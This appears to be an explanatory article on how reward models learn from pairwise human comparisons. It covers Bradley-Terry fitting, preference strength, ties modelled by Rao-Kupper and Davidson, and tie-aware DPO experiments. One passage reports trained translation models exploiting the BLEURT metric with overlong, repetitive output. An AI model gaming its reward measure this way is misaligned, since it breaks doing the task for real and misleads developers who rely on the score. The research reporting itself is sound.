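# How the strength of human preferences, and indifference, affect what is learned from pairwise comparisons

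## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and the strength of a preference

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each option a score intended to match human judgment. The options can be anything people can judge, such as chatbot answers to the same question or clips of a walking robot. Developers fit reward models mostly to pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks the better one. They then use the scores to train an AI system, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

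A comparison of this kind shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices do not show which preference is stronger. The paper defines preference strength as the difference between the two options' utilities, the values the person puts on them. Knowing the order of the options is enough to choose between them when outcomes are certain. It is not enough when a system must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in disaster, because the possible gain must then be large enough to justify the risk.

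The true gap is the difference between the values a person places on two options, and the learned gap is the difference between the scores a reward model gives the two options. The true gap is zero when the person is indifferent and small when the preference is weak.

### From comparisons to a trained system

The modern procedure goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a program to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving it the score or a hand-written goal. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds on average to answer. A neural network, the reward model, learned a reward from their answers. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves behaviour by trial and error, trained the policy (the part that chooses actions) to maximise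 the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists practical advantages of training the reward model and the policy separately. Developers can train the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own, and the policy can train on behaviour that no person has labelled. The survey covers robotics, games and image generation as well as chatbots.

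For language models, developers usually start from a model already trained to follow instructions. They sample two answers to each prompt, ask people which is better, and fit the reward model to those choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual reward model as a language model with one small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. Developers can generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score ("best-of-N" sampling). They can also use the score to train the policy, with a penalty that grows as the policy's answers drift from those of the starting model.

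Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, while training a policy also depends on the size of the gaps between them, as the formulas below show.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two options and d = r(A) − r(B) for the gap between them. Then

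P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the gap is zero.

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)). Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all comparisons.

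| Reward gap d | Chance of choosing A | Loss if the person chose A | Loss if the person chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |

When the model scores A only 0.1 above B, the loss is almost the same whichever one the person chooses, because the model gives them nearly equal chances of being chosen. When the gap is 3, the loss is close to zero if the person chooses A and about sixty times as large if they choose B. A few surprising answers on pairs that the model scores far apart can therefore change the model substantially.

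### Strength as consistency of choice

The formula doesn't include a measure of preference strength, so the different gaps that training produces come from how consistently people choose. Suppose a hundred people compare A with B and 75 choose A. The average loss is lowest when d = log(75/25), or about 1.1. If 95 choose A, the best gap is about 2.9. If all hundred choose A, no finite gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only other limits on training stop the gap from growing.

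*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that choice frequency is a poor measure of what matters to people. Whitfill and Slocum imagine one pair of answers that differ only by an obvious spelling mistake and another in which one answer gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign both improvements the same size. They also note that preference datasets typically hold only one comparison for each pair of answers. One choice is not enough to estimate a frequency, so the learned gap for a given pair has to come from similar pairs, through what the network has learned about the features of answers that tend to win.

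Even with plentiful data, the learned gap between two options is measured relative to the random error in a person's choices. Fang and colleagues describe one derivation of the model, which adds an independent random error to the utility of each option and has the person choose the option with the higher total. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. A learned gap of 1 is one unit on the scale of that error, so a person who chooses more carefully produces larger gaps even if they don't care more about the outcome.

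A variant of the model in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) makes this explicit by multiplying the gap by a number θ for each annotator, where a lower θ means noisier choices. An annotator with a true gap of 3 and θ = 1 chooses A 95.3% of the time, as does an annotator with a true gap of 1 and θ = 3. We cannot tell from their choices alone which of them has the stronger preference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers such a multiplier harmless as long as it is the same for every comparison, because it only scales all the rewards together. The scaled rewards still rank the options correctly, but they don't give an absolute measure of how much anyone cares.

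The estimated gap also depends on the assumed form of the noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the chance of choosing even a far better clip is at most 95%. If 90% of answers favour A, the plain formula gives a gap of 2.2, while their assumption gives 2.8.

Rewards also have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every score leaves every gap, and so every predicted choice, unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that for language models, one can even add a different amount for each prompt without changing any predicted preference, since people only compare answers to the same prompt. So if a recipe scores 4 and a piece of legal advice scores 2, the recipe is not necessarily the better answer, or even a good one.

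### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues worked out how to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the training goal described earlier, which is high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under the best policy for this goal, the probability of each answer is exactly the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

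In this solution, a larger learned gap changes the odds of answer A against answer B more. With β = 1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.1, a gap of 1 by about 2.7, and a gap of 3 by about 20. If the learned gaps have the right direction but the wrong size, the policy will still shift the odds the right way for every pair of answers, but by the wrong amount.

DPO rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward equals β × log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. Subtracting the reward of B from the reward of A cancels the prompt term. DPO puts the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of d and trains the language model directly on that loss, so the language model also serves as an implicit reward model.

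DPO removes a stage of training but keeps the assumption about how people choose. Lambert notes that it weights every pair equally in the loss, whether the person found the preferred answer barely better or far better. Researchers have proposed several variants to change this.

### What a near-even answer can come from

When people split about evenly between two options, a Bradley-Terry model learns a gap near zero between the options' scores, implying that they are nearly equally good. Suppose a café owner asks her customers which of two coffees, A and B, is better, and about half say A. At least five different situations could produce this result.

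- Indifference: the customers taste both coffees with care and hold them to be equally good.
- A weak preference: they like A slightly better, and would pick it on perhaps 55 mornings out of 100.
- Inability to compare: A tastes better, B comes from a farm that treats its workers better, and the customers cannot weigh taste against working conditions. A small improvement in A's taste would tip an indifferent customer towards A. It would not help these.
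- A missed difference: B contains an ingredient that will make them ill, and in the morning rush nobody notices.
- Disagreement between people: half the customers love A and dislike B, and the other half feel the opposite.

Pooling votes from people who disagree can hide strong preferences. If half the customers have a true gap of +3 and half have one of −3, the votes split evenly and the learned gap is zero, although no customer is close to indifferent. Fang and colleagues review a statistical extension for this case, a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models with one for each group of people, but note that such mixtures are notoriously hard to analyse.

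Xing is concerned with differences that people miss. He separates comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", and notes that standard reward modelling treats both as a small gap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a different distinction in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that can be measured and used for training. But some people have no view and answer only to be cooperative. Some form a preference on the spot, and others interpret a word such as "helpful" in their own way, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Experiments are needed to show whether researchers can tell these cases apart in real data.

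### The answers that people may give

How much the dataset records about the strength of a preference depends on which answers annotators can give. Under forced choice, they must pick A or B, so an indifferent annotator's choice is recorded in the same way as a strong preference.

A tie option lets the annotator answer "about equal". Christiano and colleagues recorded this answer as half a vote for each clip. The loss for such a comparison is lowest when the two rewards are equal, so a tie pulls the learned gap between them towards zero. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined ties in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%, and it rose to 21.1% where the decisive votes were close to even.

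On a graded scale, annotators record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that has no tie because its number of steps is even. Most developers then discard the strength and train only on which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its loss included a term that favored a larger gap between the learned scores when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. The Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing returns from it.

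In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people used a graded scale to compare chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal details. Of the 821 usable judgments, 148 were "about the same". Ten participants judged some of their pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the pairs they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". This is what we would expect if people judge more consistently when their preferences are stronger, though 75 repeated judgments from ten people are thin evidence. The researchers fitted their reward model only to the 291 pairs with clear preferences.

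Some formats also let annotators decline to judge. Christiano and colleagues accepted "unable to compare" as an answer and left those pairs out of the data. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators checking language models' answers had four labels: A, B, "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". The last label separates indifference from inability to judge, but it also covers pairs that the annotator could judge and found equally bad.

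### Four views of weak preferences and ties

Researchers have responded to weak and tied answers in four main ways. Some leave them out because they think clear choices carry the most reliable information and are enough to train a good reward model. Others record ties and give them their own probability, as Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) did in their extensions of paired-comparison models. Whitfill and Slocum argue for asking people directly how strongly they prefer one answer, since no number of choices alone reveals how much an improvement is worth. Xing, like Ghafouri and colleagues, questions whether a weak answer shows a weak preference, because it may instead reflect inattention or the lack of any settled preference.

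Much of the dispute is about whether the consistency of people's choices measures how much a difference matters or only how easy it is to see. The views also differ on whether a tie means that two options are equally good, and on whether close pairs give a reward model useful information or mostly add noise. Finally, they rest on different assumptions about how the finished reward will be used. Ranking the answers to one prompt takes less information than weighing a large gain on one prompt against small losses on many others.

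## The view that clear either-or choices are enough

A developer who trains only on clear choices discards what annotators said about the strength of their preferences, and often discards their weak and tied answers too. This is reasonable if the reward model can learn strength without being given it, or if its users only need to know which option is better. Annotators also make fewer mistakes on clear pairs.

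### Strength that nobody labelled

In an appendix to *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues explain how a reward model can learn about the strength of preferences even if each pair is judged only once. Neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar answers, so they can pool similar comparisons. Suppose a hundred different pairs each contain one well-organized answer and one that is messier but otherwise much the same, and people choose the well-organized answer in 75 of them. The model will learn to score the well-organized answers about 1.1 higher, as if a hundred people had judged a single pair.

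Choices can reveal something about the strength of people's preferences even if people make the same choice every time. If they always choose an accurate answer with two typos over an inaccurate answer with none, accuracy must matter more to them than avoiding two typos. Many such choices together narrow down how much each feature matters.

Kaufmann and colleagues measured how much preference strength a model recovers in this way. They invented reward functions for options with 20 attributes, simulated 50 comparisons for each function, and trained a small network on the choices alone. They then correlated the sizes of the true reward gaps with those of the learned gaps. The correlation averaged 0.53 both when the simulated person made occasional errors, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and when the simulated person always chose the better option. Error-free choices don't depend on the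 size of the gaps, so in that case the network must have inferred the gaps from how the attributes traded off.

A correlation of 0.53 is a modest success. It leaves about 70% of the variation in the true gaps unexplained, and it fell to about 0.35 with half the data. When the researchers also gave the network simulated response times, using their own method, the correlation rose to 0.67 or 0.68.

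Christiano and colleagues provide evidence from trained policies. In some of their experiments, a program replaced the human judges and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 comparisons, their simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. The relative sizes of rewards matter for learning these tasks, so a reward model that captured only the order of the clips would probably have done worse. Comparisons also worked much better than fitting the reward model to the clips' true numerical scores, probably because their scale varied so much.

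The robots are a favorable case, though, because the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards at each moment, so a choice between two clips also gives information about the size of those rewards. If a clip with three short steps beats a clip with one long stride, the stride is worth less than three short steps. Reward models for chatbots usually give one score to a whole answer, so they can't learn from sums in this way.

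### Uses that need only the order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model doesn't need to get the gaps right at all. They ask only for "order consistency", which means that the model gives the better of any two options the higher score. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, then for every pair of options that differ in true reward,

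(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0.

If the true values of three answers are 1, 2 and 3, a model that scores them 1, 10 and 1,000 is order-consistent because it ranks them in the same order. Best-of-N sampling will therefore pick the same answer using either the model's scores or the true values.

To test the idea, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and used the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They compared this with a Bradley-Terry model on six language models and two datasets, using each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifier generally picked better answers, although the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the training labels were wrong. An existing reward model supplied both the training labels, with errors added, and the final evaluation, so the experiment provides no direct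 evidence about human judges.

This argument doesn't extend to training a policy, where the size of the gaps also matters. Whitfill and Slocum prove that order alone is not enough to determine trade-offs between prompts.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which agrees with enough of the annotators' answers will mostly order options correctly, but their proof requires agreement above 85%. Even a perfect reward model can't reach that level if annotators are wrong more than 15% of the time. For pairs so close that annotators might as well guess, the proof guarantees only a 25% chance of the right order, compared with 50% from flipping a coin.

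### Why clear pairs are easier to learn from

Annotators choose the better answer more often when the two answers differ more in quality. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a language model produces two answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve, and annotators choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. Annotators of standard skill choose the better answer about 67.5% of the time when the variance of the rewards is 1, and about 84.3% of the time when it is 10. A developer who wants cleaner labels can therefore show annotators answers that differ more, or hire more careful annotators.

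Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, work out how much clearer preferences could help. They measure "regret", the true reward lost, averaged over prompts, when a system picks the answer its reward model scores highest instead of the answer that is really best. They then assume that close calls are rare. More precisely, the share of prompts on which the best answer beats a given rival with a probability of at most 1/2 + t must be no more than

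c × t^(α/(1−α)),

where c is a constant and α is a number between 0 and 1. Higher values of α mean clearer preferences. Under this assumption, regret is at most a constant times

(squared error of the reward model)^(1/(3−2α)).

Suppose the squared error is 0.01 and ignore the constant. Without the assumption, the exponent is 1/3 and the bound is about 0.22. With α = 0.5 the bound is 0.10, and as α approaches 1 it falls towards 0.01. The bound is lower because, when the best answer is far ahead, a reward model's scores for both answers can be somewhat wrong and still put the right one first. If halving the bound takes ten times as many comparisons when preferences are as clear as possible, it takes about a thousand times as many without the assumption.

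The assumption describes how far apart the available answers really are, and removing close pairs from the training data doesn't change that. Users will still send prompts for which the two best answers are nearly equal, so the result doesn't prove that developers should delete close pairs. The result is also an upper limit on regret, so actual regret without the assumption may be much lower.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, used simulations to test the effect of larger gaps between items' scores. They gave 16 items true scores between −1 and 1. They made a second version with the same order but evenly spaced scores, so that no two items were closer than 0.125. For each version they simulated choices, trained a network on them, and checked how many pairs it put in the right order. The network trained on the evenly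 spaced version was substantially more accurate when data were scarce. Its advantage was largest for the pairs that were originally closest, and shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

The experiment spread the scores apart by changing how much the simulated people cared, which a developer can't do with real people. The new spacing also erased the original strengths of preference, so the experiment shows only that larger gaps between scores make the order easier to learn.

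Pukdee and colleagues also found that even when the gaps are large, the training pairs must cover the kinds of differences that will matter later. They measure this coverage as "connectivity". When connectivity is low, two reward functions can nearly agree on all the training pairs and still disagree on new ones. In the simulations, connectivity and accuracy both fell when the comparisons came mostly from low-scoring items or mostly from high-scoring ones.

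They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the smallest gaps but beat HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which had larger ones. Those two datasets emphasize safety, while the test covered general instructions, so their gaps partly reflected qualities other than those tested. UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test, and four datasets are too few to say how much each factor matters.

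### What developers have done with close pairs

Early practice allowed for more than clear either-or choices. Christiano and colleagues kept ties in their data and considered them informative if they were not too common. They also allowed for random answers because they thought people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. This reduces the effect of such mistakes on the reward model. If the model scores A 10 points above B and someone chooses B, the plain Bradley-Terry loss is about 10, but with their 10% allowance for random answers it is about 3.

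By 2024, some large developers were leaving out close pairs. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators rated the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than the other. Meta used only pairs from the top two levels to train its reward model and for DPO, and discarded pairs with similar responses. In describing this rule, Meta doesn't compare it with training on all four levels.

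The developers of Qwen2, a family of Chinese language models, got clear pairs in another way. They sampled several responses to each prompt and had a reward model select the best and the worst, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues consider this selection effective but wasteful, although they found that adding nearly tied pairs to ordinary DPO made its results worse.

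These rules are from 2024, and the companies may have changed them since. In research, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that most methods still treated every pair alike. Exceptions include methods that give more weight to pairs with larger reward gaps and one that trains on easy pairs before harder ones.

When a reward model selects the pairs, "clear" means that the model gives the two answers very different scores, which is not the same as a person strongly preferring one of them. *RS-DPO* (2024), for example, keeps pairs whose score gap exceeds a threshold. The paper tests this method with two reward models of the same design trained on different amounts of data. One spread its scores more widely, so more pairs passed the threshold. If a reward model gives two equally good answers very different scores, the method will also treat them as a clear pair.

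### One answer for each pair

The weakest part of the case is the claim that choices reveal the strength of preferences. Sun and colleagues note that a dataset with N answers often contains only N/2 comparisons, so each answer appears just once. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, and the average chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons. A network trained on a typical preference dataset can't learn how much people care about a feature it doesn't detect.

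Even the ratio between two learned gaps depends on the assumed shape of people's errors. Suppose people choose the better answer 75% of the time in one pair and 99.9% of the time in another. The second gap is 6.3 times as large as the first under the Bradley-Terry model, but 4.6 times as large under the older Thurstone model, which assumes normally distributed errors. Both models put the answers in the same order, and a developer with one judgment per pair can hardly tell which ratio is closer to the truth.

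People's choices sometimes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the version of the model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, and that more data cannot remove the remaining error. After 131,072 simulated comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when choices followed the model and 6.6 points when they did not.

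They warn that the model may fit poorly when someone creates the winning answer by editing the losing one. Meta did something similar for some Llama 3 prompts, where annotators improved the response they had chosen and Meta ranked the edited version above the original.

Discarding weak answers can distort the estimated strength further. Suppose 100 people compare A with B: 40 find A much better, 20 find A slightly better, 30 find B slightly better and 10 find B much better. A wins 60 to 40 across all the answers, which gives a log-odds gap of 0.4. If the developer keeps only the strong answers, A wins 40 to 10 and the gap is 1.4.

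The size of a gap is also hardest to estimate from clear pairs. Near an even split, raising the estimated chance of choosing A from 50% to 51% changes the gap by only 0.04. Raising it from 98% to 99% changes the gap by 0.70, so a small error in the probability causes a large error in the gap. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. A developer who keeps only clear pairs gets more reliable answers about which option is better, but loses the pairs that are most useful for estimating how much better it is.

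## The view that ties should be recorded and modelled

When a person answers "about equal", the developer learns that the two options are probably close in value to that person. Forcing a choice loses this information, and so does deleting the tied pairs afterwards. Using it requires a model of when people call two options equal. Most such models start from the fact that people don't notice very small differences.

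In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce illustrated this with a row of 401 cups of coffee. The first cup contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker will call every neighbouring pair equal. Yet the same drinker may strongly prefer the first cup to the last.

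If indifference includes failing to notice a difference, it is not transitive. A can tie with B, and B with C, even though A clearly beats C. Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. In the simplest semiorder, a person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold, the just-noticeable difference. A tie then shows that the two values are close, but not that they are equal.

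### Two formulas for ties

Rao and Kupper added such a threshold to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. They reasoned, as Chen and colleagues recount, that some judges "may not be able to express any real preference" when a difference is too small for their senses. In their model, a person perceives the true gap d plus a random error, and answers "equal" if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold α in either direction. With θ = e^α, the probabilities are

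P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d)),

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^d),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins).

If θ = 1, there is no threshold and the formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model. A larger θ produces more ties. Two options of exactly equal value tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so they tie half the time when θ = 3.

If θ = 3 and the true gap is 1 in favour of A, then A wins with probability 1/(1 + 3 × 0.368) = 0.475, and B wins with probability 1/(1 + 3 × 2.718) = 0.109. The probability of a tie is 8 × 0.475 × 0.109, or 0.415.

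Davidson objected in 1970 that this model breaks a rule Luce had proposed in 1959, the choice axiom. According to the axiom, the odds of A beating B should depend only on the values of A and B, which here means odds of e^d, whether or not people may also declare a tie. With a gap of 1 the odds should be 2.72 to 1, but in the example they are 0.475 to 0.109, or 4.35 to 1. Davidson kept the odds at e^d and made the chance of a tie proportional to the square root of the product of the two chances of winning:

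P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2)),

P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins)).

The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and ν = 1 again means that equals tie half the time. The two models then give these probabilities:

| True gap | Rao-Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 / 0.500 / 0.250 | 0.250 / 0.500 / 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475 / 0.415 / 0.109 | 0.387 / 0.470 / 0.143 |
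| 3 | 0.870 / 0.114 / 0.016 | 0.668 / 0.298 / 0.033 |

In Davidson's model, allowing ties reduces both options' wins by the same proportion. In Rao and Kupper's model, it reduces the worse option's wins by a larger proportion, because most of those wins come from small errors of perception that now fall below the threshold for stating a preference.

This matters to developers who discard ties. If people answer as Davidson assumed, the remaining choices still have odds of e^d, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them learns the right gap. But if people answer as Rao and Kupper assumed, the fitted model learns a gap of log 4.35, or 1.47, when the true gap is 1. Forced choices alone can't show which model of ties is closer to the truth, because they contain no ties.

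### How forced choices shrink the learned gap

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, studied what happens when annotators would like to declare a tie but must choose one answer. They give an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, in which a user asks for help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user has in mind, and the other asks what kind of program. Ten reward models trained on the dataset scored the two answers an average of 0.0027 apart, but the dataset records one as chosen and the other as rejected.

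Suppose people follow the Rao-Kupper model and, when they would have declared a tie, pick either side with equal probability. Half of the ties then go to each option. In the example above, people choose A with probability 0.475 + 0.415/2 = 0.683. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices learns the gap that matches this probability, log(0.683/0.317), which is 0.77 instead of 1. For any gap, Liu, Ge and Zhu derive

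learned gap = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))].

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the gap, but the better option still has the higher score in every pair. The term's magnitude is always below log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.51 when θ = 3.

Small gaps shrink by a larger proportion than large ones, which changes the trade-offs between them. With θ = 3, a true gap of 0.1 becomes 0.075, a loss of a quarter, while a gap of 3 becomes 2.54, a loss of about 15%. A gain of 3 should be worth 30 gains of 0.1, but under the learned rewards it is worth about 34. At this value of θ, the ratio of two gaps is never distorted by more than one third.

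The bias is serious only where people would declare a tie very often. For very small gaps, the proportion of the gap that is lost equals the square of the chance that two equal options tie, so a chance of one half gives the loss of a quarter above. In Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate for closely matched chatbots is 21.1%, which would shrink small gaps by only about 4.5%.

### If people don't split ties at random

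The result assumes that people break ties at random. But when the perceived gap is below the threshold, a person may still have a faint sense that A is better and follow it when forced to choose. The person then picks A whenever the perceived gap is above zero. This is the Bradley-Terry model, so the bias disappears. Or people may break ties by habit, for example by picking the longer answer. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry model would learn in each case, with θ = 3 and a true gap of 1.

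| What happens to the ties | A's share of the choices | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| People pick at random | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| People follow the faint difference they sense | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| People always pick A, the longer answer | 89.1% | 2.10 |
| People always pick B, the longer answer | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| The developer discards the ties | 81.3% | 1.47 |

In the fourth row, the worse answer gets the higher score. Forced choice is therefore not guaranteed to preserve the order of each pair if people break ties in favour of some irrelevant feature. More data won't fix this, because the habit pushes every such choice in the same direction. An explicit tie option would prevent the error, as long as people use it.

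Liu, Ge and Zhu tested the bias in a simulation with an invented reward function. They trained one network using the Rao-Kupper model on data with ties recorded, and another using the Bradley-Terry model on data where ties were broken at random. The average error in the second network's reward gaps was larger than in the first's, by 0.02 when θ was 2 and by 0.04 when θ was 10. The direction of these differences fits the theory, but they are small.

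They also tried to correct the bias in HH-RLHF, where annotators had no tie option. During training, they solved the formula above for the true gap and used it to adjust the loss. With θ = 5, a small language model trained with DPO picked the preferred answer in 60.4% of test pairs, compared with 53.3% without the correction. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge, and in 53.7% with Qwen2. It's hard to say why accuracy improved, because the bias doesn't change which answer is ahead, and removing it should make no difference to a test of which answer is preferred. The correction may have helped by changing training in some other way.

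The researchers had no human-labelled ties, so in their last experiment they used the same two language models to identify ties. Llama 3 labelled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. As the researchers raised the share of these ties in the training data, DPO with the Rao-Kupper model beat ordinary DPO by a growing margin. The margin was widest when all the pairs were ties, but ordinary DPO was then learning from arbitrary winners. The result therefore shows that treating ties as wins harms training, rather than that a model learns much from ties alone.

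### Direct preference optimization with ties

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with two versions that replace the Bradley-Terry formula, one with Rao and Kupper's and the other with Davidson's. They set θ = 3 in the first and ν = 1 in the second, so that under either formula two equally good responses tie half the time.

For translation, a language model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality, scored them against a human translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the pairs were ties. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers trained a model with DPO on an existing set of human comparisons. For each post, they then marked as tied the pair of summaries with the smallest gap between the model's learned scores, which made about 15%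 of the pairs ties.

Ordinary DPO cannot represent a tie, so when training it the researchers labelled the slightly higher-scoring answer in each tied pair as the winner. If the model has already learned a gap of 2 in favour of that answer, ordinary DPO still widens the gap, with a force of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The tie-aware versions instead pull the gap back towards zero, with a force of 0.67 for Rao-Kupper and 0.23 for Davidson. They also treat clear wins differently. When a clear pair has a gap of 2, the Rao-Kupper version widens it with a force of 0.29 instead of 0.12, because a person who could have declared a tie but chose a winner has given stronger evidence of a difference.

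The table shows each method's best result and how far the model had drifted from the starting model to reach it. Drift is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The translation scores are for Chinese to English. The summary score is the share of 256 comparisons in which a separate reward model ranked the trained model's summary above a human one.

| Training | Translation score | Drift | Summary win rate | Drift |
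|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao-Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

The table leaves out one run of ordinary DPO that scored 67.7 with translations three times as long as the human ones. BLEURT did not penalize the repetition in these long translations, but they scored lower than the starting model's on COMET, another automatic measure.

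Adding ties to the training data lowered ordinary DPO's best scores, and modelling the ties recovered most of the loss. The tie-aware versions didn't beat ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but they reached similar quality with less drift. In the summary task, at a drift of 10 to 13, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs won 63.7% of comparisons, the Rao-Kupper version 68.0% and the Davidson version 67.6%. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance with 256 comparisons, and the experiments used a single random seed.

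The lower drift follows from DPO's formula for the best policy. If people split evenly between two answers, the best policy keeps the answers' relative odds the same as in the starting model. Each tie therefore keeps the policy close to the starting model on a kind of difference that people don't care about.

The results were more mixed for French to English. The tie-aware versions matched ordinary DPO on BLEURT, but many of their runs produced translations 20% to 60% too long, and their best COMET scores were slightly lower. Drifting less did not always prevent them from exploiting the measure.

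The clearest benefit was in the learned gaps on new Chinese-to-English pairs. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs, the gaps on tied pairs averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. The model usually gave one of two equally scored translations a near-certain probability of being better, and the direction varied from pair to pair. With the Rao-Kupper version, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation was 1.3.

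The researchers then used the learned gaps to classify pairs as clear or tied. Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs correctly classified 87.1% of the clear pairs but only 33.1% of the ties. The Rao-Kupper version was less accurate on clear pairs, at 74.5%, but much more accurate on ties, at 71.7%.

### Ties as half votes, and finer labels

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) agree that developers should keep ties but think the Rao-Kupper model is needlessly complicated. They argue that a reward model has to score answers but doesn't need to predict how often people will declare a tie. The Rao-Kupper model also adds a parameter that developers must tune, and would need more parameters for labels such as "slightly better".

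They give each label a number Z between 0 and 1 instead, and use the loss

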